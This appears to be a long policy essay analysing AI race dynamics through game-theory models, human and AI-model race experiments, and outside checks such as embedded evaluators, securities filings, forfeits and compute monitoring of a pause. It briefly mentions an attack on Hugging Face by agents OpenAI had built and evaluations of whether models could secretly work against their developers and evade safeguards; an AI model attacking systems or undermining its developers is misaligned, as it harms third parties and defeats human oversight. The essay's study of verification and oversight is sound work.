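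Until then, a company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. Each company discounts future profits at the rate r.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. If both companies race, each company's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, which in this model means moving along the safety line at speed 0.5, each company's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 and neither runs any risk.

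The hazard can change as the companies pull away from safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth as much as it is under the changing hazard. If the hazard is constant above the line, as in most of the examples below, it equals the effective hazard.

### When slowing down pays

If both companies are level on the safety line, pacing together forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4 times current profit to each of them. Racing together forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard) = 1/(2 + hazard) times current profit.

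If the hazard is 0.3, racing is worth 0.435, which is more than pacing is worth. A company that races from the start is never behind, so its rival cannot make the race more dangerous than a joint race, and a slower rival leaves it with more profit. The company can therefore count on at least 0.435 whatever its rival does, so no understanding to pace forever would last. By pacing together, the companies avoid the hazard but give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5. If the effective hazard is below that figure, they value the growth more than the safety.

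If the hazard is 0.8, racing is worth only 0.357, and both companies would rather pace. Each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. The threat is believable because a company whose rival always races does best by racing too. Slowing down alone would lose it growth of (1 − g)α, here 1.0, because the rival's progress would reduce its profit either way. In return, it would avoid a hazard of only 0.8, and only while it was still ahead.

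When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, companies can keep pacing if they expect each other to pace, but will race if they expect each other to race. This resembles the stag hunt in the opening section's payoff tables. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes public discussion for mostly assuming a prisoner's dilemma instead.

Above 1.0, a company in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. It can stay at the safety line, without risk, until the rival catches up, and that safe period is worth more than the lead it loses. Pacing is still an equilibrium, meaning neither company can gain by abandoning it alone, but racing at all times no longer is.

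Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range, in which the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the line and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts on the line with a lead of 0.1 over a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and then both race. Slowing first is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races.

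The difference is only about 1.5%. If the rival instead joined the leader in pacing after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370, and the leader would choose it. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. Karnofsky thought an offer to pause was most convincing when it came from the leader, but in this example the rival's promise is the one that would change the outcome.

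The danger has to be large for shared risk to make rivals slow down. Suppose that racing together would double both companies' profits every year, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing company does. The companies can sustain pacing only if a year above the safety line carries at least a 29% chance of disaster. If safety advances nine tenths as fast, a 7% chance is enough. Companies that put the chance at 2% a year would race in both cases.

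Companies that have already crossed the line are even harder to stop. With the original numbers and a hazard of 0.8, two evenly matched companies pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.1 units of time, or roughly seven weeks if a joint race doubles profits every year. If safety would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose growth by pausing and still be in danger. Amodei wants a slowdown because he thinks capabilities are advancing faster than safety, but companies in this model are least likely to pause when safety is far behind.

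This result depends on the assumption that existing models stay dangerous during a pause. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, instead assumes that the danger comes from developing new technology and disappears as soon as everyone stops. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI had already built, which favours the first assumption. But a company can also switch off or restrict a dangerous model it has built, and neither analysis includes that choice.

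### When a rival can race in secret

A company usually has its best models for some time before it releases them, so its rivals see only what it could do a while ago. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. The capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. If one company secretly starts to race, the other keeps pacing for a time L before it finds out. It then races too, but the company that cheated permanently keeps a lead of (1 − g)L.

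They write the value of cheating as B(L), where L is the lag. B(L) adds the profits from the period when the rival is still pacing to those from the joint race that follows. With a hazard of 0.8 and the other numbers as before, B(L) is about 0.435 − 0.078e^(−2.3L). With no lag, cheating is worth 0.357, the same as a joint race. This is less than the 0.4 that pacing is worth, so nobody cheats. The value of cheating rises with the lag and reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.35. With a longer lag, cheating is worth more than pacing, and joint pacing breaks down.

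The same formula gives the longest lag that joint pacing can survive at other hazards:

| Hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing survives any lag |

Inspection matters most when the companies think the danger is moderate. If they think it is small, they will race no matter how well they can monitor each other, and if they think it is very large, neither gains by cheating, even in secret. When they think it is moderate, a company's promise to slow down is believable only if its rival would discover a breach soon enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the delay in that discovery.

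If a joint race doubles profits every year, a lag of 0.35 is about six months. Six months isn't a suitable target for inspectors, because a discount rate of 3 makes the companies extremely impatient. On the same conversion, they value a profit one year away at only an eighth of a profit today. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the longest tolerable lag to about 0.8, because more patient companies care more about the long race that would follow if a rival caught them cheating.

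Both companies racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is above 1.0. Better inspection can make joint pacing possible, but two companies may still race if each expects the other to.

Detecting a rival's stop sooner can even do harm if companies cannot restart after stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If companies learn of a stop very slowly, stopping first is so unattractive that both may race until disaster strikes. If they learn of it fast enough, both eventually stop. But when each company also suspects that the other might never stop, a moderate improvement in detection can do harm, because companies then have little to lose by waiting for confirmation while stopping first is still unsafe. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until the disaster.

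This problem should be smaller with a reversible pause, since a company that stops first can start again if its rival doesn't follow. That is another reason for the small steps Schelling recommended.

### The suicide region

The finance scholar David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025. Tan models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first wins a prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both players suffer the same disaster.

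Suppose that deploying a system lowers the deployer's payoff by 8, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 100, and the winner gets the whole prize, worth 20. The player who deploys first expects to gain 16 from the prize, lose 20 from the risk of disaster and lose 8 from deploying, for a total of −12. If the rival deploys first, the other player still expects to lose 20 from the risk of disaster and wins nothing. Since −12 is better than −20, each player wants to deploy before the other, even though deploying first brings an expected loss.

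The expected loss of 20 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so players deploy whenever the expected prize exceeds the cost of deployment, which happens once the prize is worth more than 10. But deployment is not worthwhile on its own merits until the prize is worth 35. Between 10 and 35 lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the loss from a disaster were 200 instead of 100, players would still deploy at 10, but deployment would not be worthwhile until the prize reached 60. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without making players more cautious.

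Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have an even stronger incentive to deploy first. Suppose a player believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then reduces its expected loss from disaster from 30 to 20, and that reduction of 10 exceeds the cost of 8. The player would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, and a worse disaster would strengthen its incentive. A careful company can use this argument to justify staying in the lead, and Tan shows how it can push a company that sincerely fears disaster to hurry.

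The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy. This leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. If both can wait without losing anything, a player that expects its rival to wait has no reason to accept −12. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so a rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model of the decision before a race begins, in which players can settle on mutual restraint if the disaster is severe enough. But if a race is under way only because each side expects the other to keep going, an agreement that changed those expectations could end it.

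In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the disaster doesn't cancel out, because the company in front controls the danger. If it slows down on the safety line, there is no risk while it stays ahead, and its rival may then slow down too. Tan's player can't reduce the danger by waiting, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at once. Fudenberg and Koh's follower also keeps earning and can catch up, whereas Tan's loser gets nothing and the game ends. If the loser in the earlier example received about 42% of the prize, the players would wait until the prize was worth 60, which is also when deployment becomes worthwhile for the two of them together.

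The same assumptions explain why Tan is less hopeful about inspection. He agrees that it helps early in the race, because a company that can confirm its rival is years away has no need to hurry. But near the end, a company that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no end, so a company always has future profits to lose by provoking its rival. If one model could win the race permanently, a company's threat to race afterwards would not deter its rival. A promise to slow routine progress is therefore easier to believe than a promise to hold back a decisive system.

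The worry about information predates both models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) described teams that could finish sooner by skimping on safety. In its model, the danger rose with hostility between the teams, generally rose with the number of teams, and was lowest when no team knew any team's ability, including its own. One case has two teams that each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, in a field where differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as skimping. The paper's formulas then give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either's ability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

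In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can use that knowledge only to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other repeatedly, and each holds back partly because the other would notice if it didn't. Information about how close a rival is tends to encourage racing, while information about whether it is keeping to the agreed pace discourages it. An evaluator who reports on a company's most capable internal model provides both kinds of information, so the report could encourage racing as well as discourage it.

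Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a conclusion between Tan's and Fudenberg and Koh's. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when there are enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains, much as Tan does, that a firm outside the race would suffer the disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and more safely, its rivals do best to slow down too, and all can end up better off.

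That contradicts Karnofsky's guess about how rivals would respond to a pause at Anthropic, but in this model rivals don't gain the extra money and staff he had in mind. The commitment also has to be convincing, because a rival that expects the slower firm to speed up again next month is still under the same pressure.

### How people and AI models played a race

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model weigh the danger exactly and race only if they expect to gain from it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Volunteers were paired online, and each played a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least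 five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

The winner could also lose everything, and the risk depended on how often they had played unsafe. A winner who had played unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser did not face this risk. Two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each, compared with about 7 each for two players in the 90% group who always played unsafe.

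In every group, players often chose unsafe development. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of each player's taste for gambling also did not predict how they played.

The best predictor of whether a player would play unsafe was what the rival had just done. Other things equal, if a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind seemed to take more risks, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han also examined these patterns only after their original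 predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

These results give some support to the idea that a company's restraint can encourage its rival's. People tended to answer safe play with safe play, much as the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when they pace. But players who don't react when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90% are unlikely to notice that the danger has crossed a cutoff. The game also leaves out shared disaster, since only a winner can suffer the setback, so it tests the pressure to keep up with a rival far better than the restraint a common danger might produce.

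In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven AI models and compared them with the human players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of any one model did, so even a model with an average close to the human one did not play like a group of people.

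The models' choices depended heavily on the instructions. Pham and colleagues tested some models with different descriptions of the company's executive, and changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Some models may not have understood the game. In a detailed comprehension test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

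Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five AI players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players did not steadily increase risk-taking, but it also changed the payoffs, so the effect of the number of players alone is unclear. None of this is good evidence about how companies behave. The human results are slightly better evidence, but volunteers playing for points don't have a board, investors or months in which to decide.

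### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a company only its future profits. They point out that companies would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else, and the people who run AI companies presumably don't want to die. But the model counts only disasters that end both companies' profits. OpenAI and its rivals stayed in business after the attack on Hugging Face. The model would not count an accident that killed many people but left the industry running, so the hazard that is supposed to restrain the companies may be much lower than the risk to the public.

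The assumption that safety advances steadily is more doubtful. In the model, safety advances at speed g even if both companies pause, and it costs them nothing. In reality, the companies do much of the safety research themselves, and according to Amodei, that research depends on having capable models to study. If a long pause cut g from 0.5 to 0.1, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and a hazard of 0.8 would no longer sustain pacing.

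Faster safety research, by contrast, makes joint pacing easier to sustain. Raising g to 0.75 lowers the cutoff to 0.25, so even a hazard of 0.3 can sustain it. When safety advances quickly, companies give up less growth by staying level with it. Spending on safety research doesn't bind a company to pause, as the opening section explained, but it can reduce the growth lost in a pause enough that the company wants one. The difficulty is who will fund the research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide their resources between safety and speed, and find that firms spend relatively less on safety as their number grows.

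Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two companies. That may be a close enough approximation for a short pause, but in a longer one, each developer that caught up would also have to prefer pacing to racing. A single developer that preferred to race could end the arrangement, because the danger depends on the company furthest ahead. The others would then face a rival that always races, and they would race too unless the effective hazard was above the upper cutoff.

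The companies in the model also know how large the hazard is and where the safety line is, while real companies disagree about both. Suppose one company believes the hazard is 0.8 and the other believes it is 0.3. The second company expects 0.435 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races, and the first company's best response is to race too, however high its own estimate of the hazard. If both announce that they want a slower pace, an outsider can't tell from the announcements which one believes the hazard is 0.3. Joint pacing lasts only if the less worried company also thinks the hazard is above the cutoff, so evidence that changes that company's mind could achieve more than further warnings from the other.

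## The view that a company can bind itself through outside checks

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep to a slower pace if each would soon find out that the other had cheated. A real company can make its own cheating easier to discover by letting inspectors in and publishing what it is doing, and it can agree to a penalty for cheating. People who favour outside checks think these steps could make a promise believable even when keeping it would hurt the company.

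Banks already use outside checks to hold borrowers to their promises. The loan agreement limits what the company may do, an auditor checks the accounts, and the bank can demand early repayment if the company breaks the agreement. By contrast, most of the AI companies' early promises were vague, couldn't be checked by outsiders, and carried little penalty if broken. If those promises failed because they were badly designed, their poor record is only weak evidence about whether better-designed ones could work.

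### Promises that nobody checked

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

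The companies averaged about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights, and eleven companies scored zero on it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but it overstates the industry's performance because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

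A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, so the figures measure disclosure better than conduct. None of the commitments required a company to stop anything, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't show whether it would keep a promise that delayed it by a year. The study is better evidence of how little outsiders could find out. The White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones specify both the goal and the evidence that would show success.

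### Six devices compared

Frontier developers already use four devices that could bind them more firmly than a promise alone. Two others, a forfeit for breaking the commitment and a rule that work cannot resume without an outsider's agreement, have only been proposed for this purpose.

| Device | Status | Who could detect a breach | Cost to the company | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk report | In use | Readers, if the evidence is in it | Criticism | Leave out the evidence or change the standard |
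| Outside review | In use | Reviewers, often months later | An expert's public disagreement | Redact the evidence or ignore the finding |
| Embedded evaluators | In use | Evaluators, perhaps within days | A published finding, and whatever staff, customers and officials do about it | Narrow the access or end it |
| Securities filing | In use | Investors and regulators | Damages and fines | Describe a pause as a possibility |
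| Forfeited money | Proposal | A judge named in the contract | The deposit | Pay it, or persuade its holder to give it back |
| Outsider's consent to resume | Proposal | The outsider, if it can see the work | A breach of contract, or no access to the chips | Replace the outsider or relabel the work |

### Reports and their reviewers

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed.

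METR was milder about the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ordinary readers could hardly have made this criticism, because they lacked the private version of the report and the extensive internal data that METR had seen. METR published its review on 5 November, and five days later, in an amended filing to investors, Anthropic treated the threshold for dramatic acceleration as met. The timing doesn't prove that the review changed Anthropic's mind.

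The correction to the report about July's models did not come until November. If a promise to pause had depended on the threshold, Anthropic could have kept working for more than three months before the public learned that the threshold might have been crossed.

The company also controls much of what readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and reprints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup might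 show other developers how to go faster.

Keeping useful information from rivals is a serious reason to redact a report, since a report that speeds them up defeats the purpose of a slowdown. But a company could also give that reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference. It therefore matters a good deal that METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

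Less careful companies could do much worse with the same mechanism. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game. He points out that even Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The model of bank supervision

Amodei takes his precedent for embedded evaluators from banking. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous bets in time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself uses this comparison and admits it is imperfect.

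The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect mainly because AI evaluators have less power. American bank examiners can demand records by law, and a bank can't choose its examiners or turn them away. They usually deliver their criticisms in confidence, but their agencies can fine the bank, restrict its business and, in extreme cases, have it closed. An AI evaluator can publish its findings, but it can't make the company act on them.

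Even examiners with legal powers can fail to make a company fix its problems. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not made the bank do so quickly enough. An AI company could likewise admit evaluators, receive accurate warnings and still carry on.

### What Anthropic has granted

In September, Amodei pledged to give evaluators employee-like access. Their work was to include checking that the company kept its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and examining both its finished models and how it trains them.

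The consulting firm Accenture was the first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for evaluators' access or reporting. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators objected to such ties.

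A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough that one client may not sway it, but it is an odd first choice by that standard.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic fits this view much better. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share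 information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

Despite these exclusions, an evaluator checking a pause can find out whether a pretraining run has started. The evaluator doesn't need to know the model's design, because a run that uses a large share of the company's chips leaves traces in schedules, budgets and staff conversations. But six people could miss a smaller breach. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

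Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. The company is setting up three tiers, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

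Nobody could stop Anthropic from ending METR's access, but METR could still tell the public that it had lost access, and outsiders would have good reason to assume the worst. A contract that required several months' notice would make the threat of disclosure more useful, because METR could keep watching while outsiders asked why the company was ending its access.

### What OpenAI has granted

Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge the day it appeared. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the four as good choices but argued that the terms of the agreements did not fulfil the pledge.

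Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

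ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and conversations with staff. This is far more access than outside testers used to get, but the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo, one of the assessors, can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

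The narrow scope of the assignments at OpenAI is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rely on a promise to stop. None of the four covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including OpenAI's internal incidents, but its assignment covers one training run. If a company promised to halt pretraining for two months and secretly began a run in the third week, METR's team at Anthropic would have a fair chance of noticing it there, but the assessors at OpenAI might miss it because they were all examining other things.

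Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the arrangement a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week there, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, and that his colleagues couldn't explain why, given what Altman had promised. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they will probably make employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

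OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase and connects them with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. But they give assessors less access than an employee has, so the complaint is justified for as long as these terms last. Mowshowitz says both OpenAI and Anthropic have found full access expensive and annoying because they have intellectual property to protect, though judging by the published terms, Anthropic has come much closer to granting it.

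### What an evaluator can verify

Better access would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues that the science of verification is less advanced than talk about it suggests. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its developers. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators.

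Her argument is strong against promises of the form "we will stop if our model becomes too dangerous", because six experts with perfect access could disagree about whether that had happened. It is much weaker against a promise to start no pretraining run before 1 March. A promise that names an activity and a date is therefore far easier for an evaluator to check, although the date may have little to do with the danger.

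### Filings, forfeits and consent

Anthropic's November filing added a check with legal force. Under American law, a company that sells shares using a document that contains an important false statement can owe damages to investors who lose money, even if it didn't mean to deceive them. The liability grows with the size of the offering, so it avoids some of the weakness of a fixed fine.

Securities law works much better against false statements of fact than against broken promises. Anthropic would have taken a legal risk if it had told investors that its models were nowhere near a threshold they had already crossed. But if it had told them honestly that it might pause and later decided not to, it would probably have misled nobody. Investors also sue to recover losses, and they may have none when a company breaks a promise to pause, because its share price may well rise.

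A forfeit avoids this because the contract can specify both the promise and the penalty for breaking it. The company would deposit money with a third party and lose it if a named judge found a breach. The deposit has to be larger if a breach is less likely to be noticed. If a pause would cost the company $10 billion in lost profit and evaluators have an 80% chance of noticing a breach, the deposit has to exceed $12.5 billion.

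Forfeits are risky even for an honest company. If the judge wrongly finds a breach 4% of the time, a company that keeps its promise still expects to lose $500 million of a $12.5 billion deposit. Choosing who receives the money is also difficult, because a rival would have a reason to allege a breach, while a friendly foundation might hand the money back.

The alternative to a forfeit is to require an outsider's consent before work resumes. The company would then have to persuade someone before restarting, whereas a forfeit lets it break its promise and argue afterwards. The rule would be hardest to evade if the data centre's owner also agreed not to run the job without the outsider's signature. Embedded evaluators are not reported to have this power at either company, and Amodei would give the power to block training to the government.

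Companies understandably fear an outsider who never agrees to let work resume. A contract could let the halt expire after six months or allow an appeal to a panel, but that would give the company a reason to wait out the halt or lobby the panel. The company could also restart the work under another name, so the contract would have to define the halted activity by something measurable, such as the amount of computing it uses.

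### How outsiders could check a halt

Pretraining is the easiest activity to check, since a frontier run needs a huge number of chips working together for weeks or months. Inspectors could start by using records of sales, deliveries and leases to establish how many chips the company controls and where they are. These records would not show what the chips were doing, and they might omit chips the company had rented through somebody else.

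Electricity use provides a second check. A hundred thousand recent AI chips, with their cooling, draw something like 150 megawatts, which is very hard to hide from a power company. If the developer had promised to switch the chips off, the meter would be nearly enough to show whether it had done so. But a company that pauses training will usually want to use the same chips to serve customers, which also takes a lot of power. Sharp swings in power use can sometimes indicate training, because thousands of chips calculate and then wait at the same time, but a developer that was cheating could smooth out the swings with dummy calculations.

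So inspectors would probably have to look at the work itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a simple form of pause in which companies use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Auditors with extensive access would check that the customers were real. The group thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. It also mentions network taps, which record the traffic between chips. These could help reveal a large pretraining run, because its chips constantly exchange results across the data centre, while separate copies of a model serving customers exchange much less.

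Reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way. Much of its computing consists of the model attempting tasks, which looks very similar to serving customers. A developer could even have another company run the attempts as an ordinary customer, then buy the results and train on them after the pause. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use. To verify this, an auditor would have to check contracts and data stores as well as chips.

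If a pause covered whole countries, inspectors would have to assume that a government might help with cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, well below what frontier models already use, and would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to operate under monitoring. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit at typical efficiency, but a thousand such clusters linked together could reach it much sooner, so the proposal relies heavily on tracking chips.

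Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, because people could still find better methods if only training were limited. Small experiments need few chips, and a researcher with a good idea may need none. Suppose a frontier training run takes 90 days, and experiments cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds each year. After a one-year halt, the company could train its postponed model in 30 days, about ten months later than it would have finished without the halt. If it trained for the full 90 days, it would get a model that would have needed three times as much computing before the halt.

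Hidden progress matters even more for short halts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of AI progress. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If developers instead always waited 14 days before using a new AI model for AI research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

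These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest a trade-off between how much a commitment achieves and how easily outsiders can check it. Halting one big pretraining run is fairly easy to check but may achieve very little. A waiting period probably does more but is harder to check, because an auditor has to look at how employees use a model and decide what counts as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice.

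### Stopping early as a signal to China

A halt that outsiders can check might also influence people who never agreed to it. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to "signal seriousness to China". It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and he cites the agreement by Scher and colleagues as an example. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

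His group was less united in the summer. Some members thought that slowing down aggressively right away would clearly be good, while others thought it neutral or only weakly good. They thought a domestic slowdown might lead China to slow down too, since China also wants AI development to go safely.

In Fearon's terms, such a pause is mostly a sunk cost, because the lost months are gone however China responds. It doesn't tie hands, since Lifland's plan allows the United States to start again. The strength of the signal therefore depends on how much the United States loses by pausing. The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. A government that intended to race could stop for a month without losing much of its lead. It would be much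 less likely to stop for nine months, but a sincere government that did so would use up most of its lead.

Amodei objects to pausing because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close, and that racing may not protect the American lead while companies cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their models. This is a good reply for a pause of two or three months. For a longer pause, the reply depends on Washington recognising in time that talks have failed, and a government that wanted to catch up would have a strong reason to prolong them.

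The two sides also disagree about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so he considers a deal with China close to essential and worth a gamble. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Someone who believes that has much less reason to give up part of the lead to send a signal.

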